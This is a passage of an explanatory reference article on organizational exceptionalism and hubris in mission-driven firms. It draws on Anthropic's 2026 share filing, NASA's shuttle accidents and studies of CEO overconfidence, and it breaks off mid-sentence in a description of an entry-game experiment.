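# Organizational exceptionalism and risk-taking in mission-driven technology firms

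## What it means for an organization to believe it is exceptional

In October 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops AI models, filed with the US securities regulator to sell shares to the public. "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, the company wrote (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Associated Press). It also warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic described a turning point in history and its own part in getting people through it, whereas most companies that go public describe a market and a product.

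Many organizations think of themselves in something like this way, and some of them are partly right. The belief matters because it can change how much risk an organization takes, which rules it keeps and how it treats partners and rivals. Organizational exceptionalism means a shared belief that one's organization is uniquely important, able or trustworthy, so that ordinary limits apply to it less. It consists of four claims:

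- Importance: our work matters more than other people's.
- Ability: we do it better than anyone else would.
- Necessity: it has to be us.
- Exemption: the usual rules fit us badly.

Both the term and the four-part definition are this reference's own, and neither is an established construct in the research literature.

People can hold some of these claims without the others. Surgeons on a transplant ward may think that their work matters more than most, and that they do it better than the hospital across town, and still follow the hand-washing rules. To think themselves necessary, they would also have to believe that without them the work would go undone or fall to someone worse, which is a claim about rivals as well as themselves. To think themselves exempt, they would have to believe, in addition, that rules written for ordinary organizations do more harm than good in theirs. The importance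 of the work does not establish this, and could as easily support tighter rules, because a mistake by the maker of a technology that might kill a great many people is worse than a mistake by a soap manufacturer.

Anthropic's public statements contain only part of this. On its page for investors, Anthropic calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", which is the claim of importance. It also writes "We strive to help", which gives the firm a role without asserting that nobody else could fill it. The company does not seek exemption from any rule in either sentence. A share prospectus is weak evidence of what people believe, since lawyers help write it for investors and regulators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company wanted to claim a big mission and also to sound as much as possible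 like a normal company. Conversations among staff when a deadline conflicts with a safety rule would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom hear them.

### Confidence, pride, hubris and narcissism

When researchers write that an organization "believes" something, they mean that its members share the belief, teach it to newcomers and use it to make decisions. They usually start from organizational identity, which the management scholar David Whetten defined as the "central and enduring attributes of an organization that distinguish it from other organizations". *Organizational Narcissism and Virtuous Behavior* (Duchon and Drake, 2009) quotes this definition and adds that members use their organization's identity as a reference point for how to do things. Wal-Mart, for example, kept its founder's original five-and-dime store as a visitor center, which *Organizational Narcissism* (Duchon and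 Burns, 2008) interprets as a deliberate display of folksy thrift. Every organization needs such a reference point, but Duchon and Drake see trouble when members give it so much weight that it partly or completely displaces the standards that prevail outside.

Justified confidence stays in proportion to a record and adjusts when the record changes, so it does not have this effect. Duchon and Burns describe a healthy form of organizational self-regard in which people know their strengths and weaknesses, look for evidence against their own views and think of success as something to earn. In the unhealthy, self-exalting form, people assume that unwelcome data are wrong and shout down contrary opinions. Justified confidence is also limited to what the record supports. A rocket company with a hundred safe landings has good reason to expect the next one to succeed, but not to skip the inspection,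 since inspections helped produce that record.

Ordinary pride is more modest still, because it concerns something people have achieved and implies nothing about what they may do next. *The dark and bright sides of hubris* (Zeitoun, Nordberg and Homberg, 2019), a review of research on corporate leaders, takes up a distinction between the "authentic" pride of the justly proud and "hubristic" pride. Hubristic pride comes from a person's faulty belief in constant success and in their supremacy over others, whatever the circumstances.

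Executive hubris is an individual leader's exaggerated self-confidence. Most of the research concerns this, usually in chief executives who overpay for other companies. Zeitoun and colleagues found that some scholars treat hubris and overconfidence as the same thing while others regard overconfidence as only one ingredient, and that researchers sometimes use identical measures for hubris and narcissism. One definition they review, by Petit and Bollaert, comes close to exceptionalism: a grandiose sense of self, a sense of superiority, and the conviction that one can operate outside the common rules and laws.

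A more recent article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, *Organizational hubris* (2024), extends the idea from the leader to the group. It defines organizational hubris as "a durable, collective attitude marked by exaggerated pride and confidence in the organization". Unlike executive hubris, this attitude is shared by many people and concerns the organization rather than the self. An engineer who is modest about her own talent can therefore share it fully, and it may persist after a board replaces a vain chief executive. Exceptionalism overlaps with organizational hubris, but only hubris is exaggerated by definition. Members of an exceptionalist organization may be right about their importance and ability, and wrong only in inferring that rules should be relaxed for them.

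Organizational narcissism is the most extreme of these ideas. The term means a collective identity that members keep up by self-aggrandizement, entitlement, denial and rationalization. Mark Stein developed it in a 2003 study of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, and Duchon and Drake report five attributes from his account:

1. Members believe that their organization is extraordinarily special and unique, to a degree that goes beyond normal pride and amounts to delusion.
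2. They have an unconscious sense of omnipotence and entitlement. Anything of value seems to belong to the organization by right, and they cannot recognize that anything valuable might exist outside it.
3. They assume omniscience, meaning that the organization already has all the information relevant to it, internal and external.
4. They dismiss other organizations, people and information, and treat them with triumphant contempt.
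5. These attitudes are so pervasive that they become a permanent part of how the organization works.

The attributes of specialness and entitlement correspond roughly to the claims of ability and exemption. The list has no counterpart to necessity, and nothing in it requires a public purpose. Long-Term Capital Management, for example, openly traded for profit. The word "narcissism" also calls for some caution. Duchon and Drake concede that diagnosing narcissistic personality disorder is somewhat imprecise even in individual patients, and mostly a matter of the clinician's judgment. Judging an organization is less precise still, because a clinician cannot examine it as a patient.

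### Mission-driven firms and the frontier AI labs

A mission-driven firm says it exists to serve a public purpose as well as to make a profit, and it recruits and makes decisions based on that purpose. It can argue for its own importance more easily than a hedge fund can, because its work is supposed to benefit outsiders too, or, in the most ambitious missions, everyone.

A company can make its mission part of its legal structure by becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Experts told Ortutay, however, that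 these arrangements leave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. By that standard, the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth is better evidence of commitment than a motto, and holding back a profitable product for the sake of the company's purpose would be stronger evidence still.

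The debate about exceptionalism in AI centers on three frontier AI labs, which are companies that develop the most capable AI models.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco and released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It is now a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic.

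Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, citing differences over OpenAI's direction on AI safety, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The company makes the Claude models, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics think the listing will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a trillion-dollar company that is losing some of the allies who helped create it.

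Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. Google DeepMind also professes a mission to benefit humanity, but it is a division of a conventional corporation and has no charter or shareholders of its own. The term "mission-driven firm" therefore describes it less well than OpenAI or Anthropic.

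### The trouble with learning from failures

Much of the case literature on hubris and narcissism concerns organizations that failed or nearly failed. Duchon and Drake illustrate organizational narcissism with Long-Term Capital Management, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the energy company Enron and the investment bank Salomon Brothers, writing after each had collapsed or come close to it. Tourish (2018), in *Towards an organizational theory of hubris*, observes that hubris has become a popular explanation for all kinds of business failure. There are two reasons to be suspicious of an explanation that fits every failure.

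In hindsight, people tend to think an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand, and they reinterpret what led up to it. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) gives the example of the computer maker Dell. In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later, when its performance had slumped, *Business Week* said Dell had succumbed to complacency and cited an unsuccessful acquisition as evidence of hubris. Rosenzweig found that since the late 1990s Dell's managers had expected their dominance to end and had been moving into related products such as storage and printers. He argues that critics could still have blamed the slump on complacency if Dell had stayed put, or on hubris if it had gone into software or consulting.

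The psychologist Barry Staw isolated the effect in an experiment. He told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than members of the other groups. They were all describing events they had just taken part in, so there is little reason to expect a more accurate account from a journalist or former employee looking back on a bankruptcy.

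Duchon and Burns write that people at Enron skirted the rules because the "rules" did not apply to them. The company's accounting is good evidence for this, since Enron booked contracts at the profits it hoped to make rather than at the lower figures market prices would have given. Duchon and Burns also count the $100 million that Enron paid in 1999 to put its name on a baseball stadium as a sign of self-aggrandizement, but plenty of companies have bought stadium names and stayed solvent. The accounting would have looked wrong to a careful auditor in 1999, while the stadium deal looks like a symptom mainly because Enron later collapsed. Their example of a healthy organization, the clothing company Liz Claiborne, had prospered, but after several years of losses it sold the brand of that name to the retailer J.C. Penney in 2011.

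Hindsight can affect even statistical studies of hubris. Researchers can rarely survey chief executives, so they infer hubris from press coverage, photographs in annual reports, pay gaps or recent financial success. Zeitoun and colleagues warn that if a measure of hubris draws on a firm's performance, using it to explain performance risks being circular.

The other reason for suspicion is selection. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 firms believe they are exceptional, and that one in ten firms fails whether or not it holds this belief. The belief then makes no difference to the failure rate, yet anyone who studies the 100 failures will find it in 60 of them and could mistake those cases for evidence that arrogance causes failure. Case studies of failures can show how common the belief is among failed firms. Finding out whether firms that hold the belief fail more often than firms that do not also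 requires data on firms that survived.

Studying only successes is no better. In their 1982 book *In Search of Excellence*, Tom Peters and Robert Waterman picked 43 excellent American companies and looked for what they had in common. Rosenzweig reports that only a third of them grew faster than the stock market over the next five years, and that profitability declined at 30 of the 35 with available data. Samples of survivors also make boldness look safer than it is, because they leave out the firms that took the same gamble and lost. Exceptionalism quite possibly makes both great success and ruin more likely, in which case people who study only failures and people who study only successes will each find the evidence they expect. There is a hint of this in research on executives. Zeitoun and colleagues found mostly harm in studies of takeovers but some benefits in studies of innovation and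 start-ups, where a founder who weighed the odds soberly might never begin.

A fair comparison would start with firms of similar age and size in the same industry, some that believe they are exceptional and some that do not, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers would also need evidence of belief that is independent of performance. Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, in *Built to Last* (1994), paired each of 18 admired companies with a comparable rival, but they took much of their data from press articles and retrospective interviews, which the companies' reputations had already influenced. Better evidence could come from recruiting material, internal memos and recorded votes that date from before the outcome, ideally read by people who do not know which firm failed. Researchers would also have to judge decisions by what the deciders could have known, because outcomes depend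 partly on luck.

No study of exceptionalism meets this standard, but some cases come closer than others. The Royal Bank of Scotland, which collapsed in 2008 after it led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro, comes close in one respect only. Largely the same managers had earlier won acclaim for buying the much larger National Westminster Bank, so their boldness alone proves little. But Zeitoun and colleagues identify a problem that observers could have noticed before the collapse. Largely the same institutional investors owned both the Royal Bank of Scotland and Barclays, the rival bidder, and each higher bid left those investors worse off.

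We don't yet know how the frontier AI labs will turn out, so hindsight can't yet distort judgments about them, though admiration or resentment of their commercial success still can. Three companies are also far too few for a statistical comparison. Dated records that insiders write now will be more useful to later researchers than anything they recall afterwards.

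## How the belief forms and resists criticism

People can come to think their organization is exceptional because outsiders keep praising it or because their own leaders keep telling them it is. *Organizational hubris*, by the management scholars Gamache, Pfarrer and Curran, builds a theory on these two routes and extends the concept of hubris from the leader to the group. The theory starts with members who identify strongly with their organization, so that belonging to it is part of how they see themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as a NASA engineer, rather than as an engineer who happens to work at NASA, will probably hear praise of NASA partly as praise of herself.

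Journalists, politicians or customers may then attribute the organization's successes to its own qualities, and members adopt that explanation. Charismatic messages from top leaders can have the same effect. The authors think either influence is enough on its own and that the two can combine. Members come to feel that success is inevitable. The authors expect this attitude to change how members treat outsiders, how outsiders see the organization, and how employees and top managers get on with each other.

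The authors propose and argue for these steps but do not test them on data, though someone could. If the theory is right, praise should make people overconfident when they identify strongly with the organization and have little effect when they identify with it weakly, for instance among temporary staff. Success that outsiders don't notice should also do less harm than success that makes the front pages.

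### How members defend a good opinion of themselves

To last, a flattering belief also has to withstand bad news. Brown (1997), in *Narcissism, identity, and legitimacy*, argues that groups and organizations protect their self-esteem much as individuals do, with defenses that relieve anxiety. The five he names are denial (refusing to accept an unwelcome fact), rationalization (giving a respectable reason for what people wanted to do anyway), attributional egotism (taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances or other people), a sense of entitlement, and ego aggrandizement (exaggerating one's own merits).

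Members defend the organization together, in meetings, memos and press briefings, because criticism of it threatens something each of them values. The labels on Brown's list are too easy to apply, since a manager who is in denial and a manager who has good grounds for rejecting a bad criticism may use the same words. One way to tell them apart is to compare how much proof they ask for before accepting a warning and before accepting a reassurance. A team that wants full statistics before it will listen to a warning but accepts a reassurance on thin evidence is basing its judgment on something other than the evidence.

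### NASA after the moon landing

The US space agency NASA is unusually well documented for such comparisons because official inquiries published its internal records after it lost two space shuttles and their crews. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. The main source on the agency's culture, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), concludes that this culture had as much to do with the Columbia accident as the foam did.

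The United States created NASA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and its staff felt that they were part of a historic struggle. The 1969 moon landing brought worldwide admiration, which strengthened their faith in their own way of working. Garry Brewer, a Yale professor of organizational behavior, later wrote that NASA came to be seen as a "perfect place", the best organization that people could create for reaching a chosen goal. This looks very much like hubris encouraged by outside praise, which was harder to discount because it was largely deserved.

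In the 1970s NASA turned from designing new spacecraft at almost any expense to flying a reusable vehicle repeatedly on a tight budget. Because it relied more on contractors, it needed better communication and closer safety oversight than the moon program had. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, employees' old image of NASA kept them from seeing that it was not perfect and never had been. They believed that only NASA could run a human space flight program. Soviet crews had been flying since 1961, but NASA's staff only grudgingly accepted that their Russian counterparts were also skilled, after the two began working closely together in 1992. Under the four-part definition, the employees' beliefs about NASA are claims of ability and necessity, and the Russian program was plain evidence against the claim of necessity.

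Outside reviewers repeatedly found that NASA's safety oversight was not independent enough. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident, recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from the programs it checked. NASA set up an office at headquarters but did not give it that authority. The field centers kept their own safety staff, whose funding came mostly from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. The same year, a White House committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine wrote that the agency had not responded sufficiently to valid criticism. In March 2000 a review team chartered by NASA warned of "success-engendered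 safety optimism" and again asked for independent oversight. In 2003 the Columbia investigators found that NASA still had not solved the problem.

Hindsight about Columbia cannot have influenced the warnings of 1990 and 2000.

NASA did follow some advice. After Challenger, it moved control of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had wanted. In 1996 it moved control back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure from before Challenger, and he resigned when he lost the argument.

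NASA's leaders also enthusiastically took up a 1995 review by a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program. The committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised the agency to reduce its own oversight and hand operations to a single contractor. NASA invited bids within months. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which was independent of the shuttle program, thought the word "mature" suggested complacency, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged the description false. NASA therefore acted quickly on a flattering review but slowly or only partly on several critical ones, an uneven standard that Brown's theory would predict. But Kraft's advice promised to save money, while most of the critics' advice would have cost money, so a manager with no illusions about NASA could have made the same choices to stay within budget.

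### How damage became normal

The normalization of deviance, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan called it in her study of Challenger, is central to the technical history of both accidents. People gradually come to accept as normal something that should not happen under their own rules, without anyone having to decide to lower the standard.

The space shuttle's design did not allow hot gas to erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rocket joints, or the fuel tank to shed debris that might endanger the vehicle. When either happened anyway, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and recommended flying with a temporary fix or none. That decision became a precedent. Later cases of similar damage fell within the "experience base", so they counted as signs that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. If a flight came back with worse damage but a safe crew,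 the experience base expanded to include that too. As the official risk rating fell, so did the time and money available for finding out why the damage occurred.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, showed how reasonable this could sound. On one flight, an O-ring had eroded through a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. Nobody understood why the erosion was deeper on some flights than on others, so there was no basis for saying it would stop at a third the next time.

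NASA came to accept foam loss in the same way over two decades. The shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark some of them, and on the first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing Columbia for launch had they known of the debris in advance. In 1983 a piece of foam about 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp, which covers a fitting that joins the tank to the shuttle. Managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the tiles, although the paperwork did not mention correcting the foam loss. By the early 1990s flight reviews treated foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a maintenance job between flights. In 1992 managers called it an accepted risk after a flight that left the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. The following year they described new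 cases as "in-family", which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a strange term for a violation of requirements.

In October 2002 a large piece of bipod foam struck part of a booster rocket. A photographic working group recommended classing the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem before the next launch or show that it was harmless. NASA had given this label to every earlier loss of bipod foam that it had noticed. This time managers declined to use it and asked for a study instead. The study's deadline slipped until after the next two planned shuttle flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

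At the review for the first of those launches, a manager argued in slides that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights, and wrongly stated that nobody had changed the ramp's design. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the area would shed no foam. The investigators later counted seven foam losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

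An organization can drift in this way without being arrogant. Engineers examined the incidents one at a time, with flights free of such incidents in between, on a vehicle that returned from every mission with many faults. Feynman compared flying on after such warnings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because a person who plays Russian roulette knows that he may die, and NASA's staff did not think they were taking that kind of risk. Self-regard matters more at the next stage, when somebody inside the organization objects.

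On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton-Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, recommended a delay because the forecast was colder than on any earlier flight and they feared that the O-rings would not seal. A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineers could point to a worrying pattern but had no data to quantify it. Thiokol's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection. NASA usually asked for proof that a launch was safe, but this time it had in effect asked its contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

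In January 2003, engineers who had seen film of foam striking the space shuttle Columbia wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Managers canceled an early request from the Kennedy Space Center and apologized to the military because it had not gone through proper channels. They told the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for pictures without explaining how, although only pictures could have shown how bad the damage was. The same managers accepted a reassuring analysis from Boeing's engineers, who had used a computer model for an impact 400 times outside its validated limits. Managers held the worrying evidence to a much higher standard than the reassuring analysis, although both concerned the same wing in the same week.

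Rank explains some of this. The chair of the mission management team had already said that foam was a maintenance matter, and the engineers did not speak up when she asked whether anybody had anything to add. People also stay silent in front of senior managers in organizations that do not consider themselves exceptional.

### What the flight record could show

While investigating the Challenger accident, Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

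Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the accident, so hindsight may have made them more pessimistic. But older evidence supported them. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring this below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that such figures came from unmanned rockets. A document from February 1985 stated that for a vehicle with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The same document cited NASA's history of success, so the agency was using past results that favored it while claiming exemption from the failure rates of other rockets.

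A good record could not settle the question, because luck could easily have produced a long run of successes on a dangerous vehicle. If every flight has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and flights do not affect one another, the chance that *n* flights in a row all succeed is *pⁿ*. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, put the shuttle's reliability at between 97% and 99%. At 98%, the chance of getting through 34 flights without a loss is 0.98³⁴, or about 0.50. Between Challenger and Columbia, NASA flew 87 missions and brought every crew home. That record did not prove that the shuttle had become much safer, since a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight would complete 87 flights safely about 42% of the time, and one with a 1 in 50 chance about 17% of the time.

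By the shuttle's last flight in 2011, NASA had lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The table compares that record with the estimates, assuming for simplicity that the risk stayed the same throughout.

| Chance of loss on one flight | Source of the estimate | Losses to expect in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers, reported by Feynman | 0.00135 | about 1 in a million |
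| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, reported by Feynman | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | Office of Technology Assessment, middle of its range | 2.7 | 75% |

Two shuttle losses are enough to rule out the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk per flight, though too few to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 50. Challenger alone should have been enough, because if the managers were right, NASA had only a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle in its first 25 flights. Under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the chance was about 22%.

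Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number. They might have been trying to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or they might have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their engineers. Only the second explanation has much to do with self-image, since in the first the managers knew the number was wrong.

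### Money, deadlines and politics

Budget cuts are the most obvious rival explanation. The shuttle program's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half, postponed safety upgrades and lost experienced people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rightly gave these cuts great weight, because a safety office without enough staff can check little, even if its leaders are humble.

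The timing fits less well. Engineers first accepted O-ring erosion and foam loss before Challenger, years before the cuts of the 1990s, although safety staff were short then too. NASA was also partly responsible for the squeeze. The Augustine committee told the agency in 1990 that it was trying to do too much with its resources. Its leaders could have dropped a major program, but they chose to keep everything and look for efficiencies. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, told an audience in 1994 that he thought warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap". Pride may have made it hard to give up a program, but so may the ordinary wish of any agency, its contractors and its friends in Congress to keep what they have.

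Schedule pressure explains more about the last months. NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. By late 2002, that meant preparing and launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. If managers had delayed the next launch to investigate foam, they would have missed the Node 2 date and left a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. This pressure probably influenced their decision not to class the October foam loss as an anomaly.

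Yet NASA also grounded its shuttles, sometimes for months, over faults it considered dangerous, such as bad wiring. Managers were willing to delay launches for problems they took seriously. Deadline pressure determined how they handled problems they had already classified as maintenance issues, but it does not explain why they classified foam loss that way.

Political demands lay behind both the budget and the deadline. In 1982 President Reagan set a goal of routine access to space, and the shuttle officially became "operational", though engineers knew it was still experimental. By 2001 the White House and Congress had put the agency on a kind of probation over the space station's costs. An agency in that position has strong reasons to sound confident, which supports Feynman's suspicion that managers were exaggerating to sell the shuttle. But their conduct in 2003 looks more like conviction.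 Someone who exaggerates only in public still has good reason to find out the truth, yet that January managers turned down the chance to look at the wing. They told investigators afterwards that the foam was not a safety issue and that nothing could have been done about it anyway, an assumption they had never studied. In the first press briefings after the accident, the program manager still doubted that foam was to blame.

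NASA's image of itself is most useful for explaining why outside correction had so little lasting effect. Between 1986 and 2003 the agency had several administrators and new directors at its main centers, and its budget and deadlines changed repeatedly, but reviewers kept reporting the same unwillingness to hear criticism. A shortage of money can explain why an agency does not buy an upgrade that a panel recommends, but not why people at NASA thought that the failure rates of other rockets had no bearing on theirs, or that Russian engineers with decades of experience had little to teach them. The persistence of this attitude through changes of leadership also fits the idea of hubris as collective and durable.

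Self-image alone does not explain how NASA responded to signs of damage, however. In December 1988, two months after flights resumed following Challenger, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found a tile missing, at a spot where a thick aluminum plate may have kept the heat from burning through. NASA supposedly had the same culture then as it did 14 years later, when it refused pictures of Columbia. People seem to have been more alert soon after a disaster than they were after 87 safe flights.

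Groups within the agency also differed from one another at the same time. Feynman found that the group responsible for the shuttle's flight software did not fool itself as the booster rocket and main engine groups did. An independent team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers treated any error it found as serious and had to trace its origin. They worked for the same proud organization under much the same political pressures, but they had colleagues whose job was to prove them wrong. The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority, which would have put a similar check on the rest of the program.

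## How the belief changes the size of the bets

NASA's staff came to accept danger gradually, over many flights. Executives and investors more often deliberately choose how much money to risk, so researchers can compare the bets of very confident people with those of others.

People who think their organization is exceptional might bet more for several reasons. They may overestimate their chance of success. They may judge their own ability correctly but forget that their competitors are just as good. Or they may believe their purpose is so valuable that a large gamble is worth taking even at honestly estimated odds. Picone, Dagnino and Minà, in *The Origin of Failure*, similarly distinguish overestimating one's own abilities from "overplacement", ranking oneself too high against others, and "overprecision", being too certain that one's estimates are accurate. These are all mistakes about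 facts, which better information could correct. How much a purpose is worth is a value judgment, so someone with an accurate view of the odds could still stake everything on it.

### Chief executives who overrate their chances

Much of the evidence comes from takeovers. A company that buys another usually pays a premium over the market price, so its chief executive is betting that he can get more out of the business than other investors expect. Mathew Hayward and Don Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions to see whether executives with more hubris paid higher premiums. According to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), they counted favorable articles about each chief executive in the business press and measured the buying company's recent performance and the executive's self-importance. All three were associated with higher premiums, especially where insiders filled the board and the chief executive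 chaired it. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when the premium and the signs of hubris were greater. These losses suggest that press praise and good results were not signs of talent that justified the higher prices.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied how chief executives handled their own stock options. These options are part of an executive's pay and give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Because a chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, a prudent one uses the options once the share price has risen well above the fixed price, sells the shares and invests the money elsewhere. Some chief executives of the 394 large American firms in the study, which covers 1980 to 1994, held on to their options instead. Malmendier and Tate classed them as overconfident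 if they ever kept an option into its last year although the shares stood at least 40% above the fixed price. For the options that executives held to the end, the shares stood a median of 253% above it.

The overconfident executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of their 662 years in the data, or 16%. The others did so in 343 of 3,249 years, or 11%. The odds of a deal (years with one divided by years without) were 0.195 and 0.118, a ratio of 1.65. Investors also thought less of the overconfident executives' deals. The buyer's shareholders lost an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% under the other executives. For a company worth $10 billion, those losses are $90 million and $12 million.

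Malmendier and Tate considered other reasons for holding options so long. Inside information seems unlikely, because these executives typically lost money by waiting and investors reacted badly to their deals. An executive who was knowingly building an empire at shareholders' expense should have cashed out early. Enjoying risk would not explain why these executives tended to pay for acquisitions in cash. Overconfidence would, because an overconfident executive thinks the market undervalues his company's shares and so is reluctant to pay with them.

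This dislike of outside money means that overconfidence can also prevent a bet. An executive may pass up a good acquisition because he thinks the loan terms are unfair. Malmendier and Tate therefore expected overconfidence to have the clearest effect in companies with plenty of cash. The odds ratio was higher in those companies, at 1.97 against 1.55 elsewhere, but the difference could be due to chance.

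### The same confidence in research and innovation

Takeovers may be the worst place to look for the benefits of confidence. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found that American companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation between 1993 and 2003. They also obtained more patents, and more citations to those patents, for the same spending on research and development. These gains appeared only in innovative industries. They held among chief executives who had been in the job longer, so it is unlikely that innovative companies were just hiring confident people.

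The earlier working paper, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010), reported that companies with overconfident executives had more volatile share returns, but that their sales, return on assets and market value relative to assets were no lower. These executives apparently took larger risks without doing worse on average.

Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that most managers are too cautious. A manager can lose his job if a project fails, whereas a shareholder who owns shares in many companies can absorb the loss and would often like him to take the risk. Overconfidence offsets some of that caution. In a takeover, however, it can lead a chief executive to think he can run a business he does not know. This seems a reasonable explanation of why overconfidence helps research but hurts acquisitions. The explanation is less reassuring when a failure would injure people outside the company, because patents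 and share prices do not measure that harm.

Kowalzick's *Hubristic CEOs Avoid Change in Firms’ Overarching Trajectories* covers about 1,200 chief executives of large American companies. The more hubristic ones made fewer changes to their firms' overall strategy and to their top management teams. Kowalzick thinks they saw little reason to question a strategy they were already pursuing. Together with the research on acquisitions, this suggests that hubristic leaders make larger bets on the existing plan, with the same advisers.

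All of these studies measure leaders. A chief executive's options are evidence of what one person thinks about a company, and flattering articles are mainly evidence of what journalists think about that person. None of the researchers measured whether engineers or middle managers shared the belief, so their results bear only indirectly on organizational exceptionalism. A shared belief could be more dangerous than a leader's private one because fewer people would object to a bad bet, or less dangerous because a large organization's budgets and committees slow everyone down. Hayward and Hambrick's finding about boards comes closest to evidence on this question, and it suggests that independent people around a confident leader make a difference.

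### Forgetting that rivals are good too

In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs. Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% put the chance that high for a business like theirs. A third were certain they would succeed. Many evidently knew that their line of business was risky but thought their own business faced much less of that risk than others did.

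Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested a version of this in the laboratory, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Groups of 12 to 16 players each started with $10 and decided, round after round, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight winners. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. The winners shared $50, with more going to those who ranked higher, and every entrant below the cut-off lost $10. If *n* people entered a market with room for *c*, and *n* was at least *c*, their combined profit was

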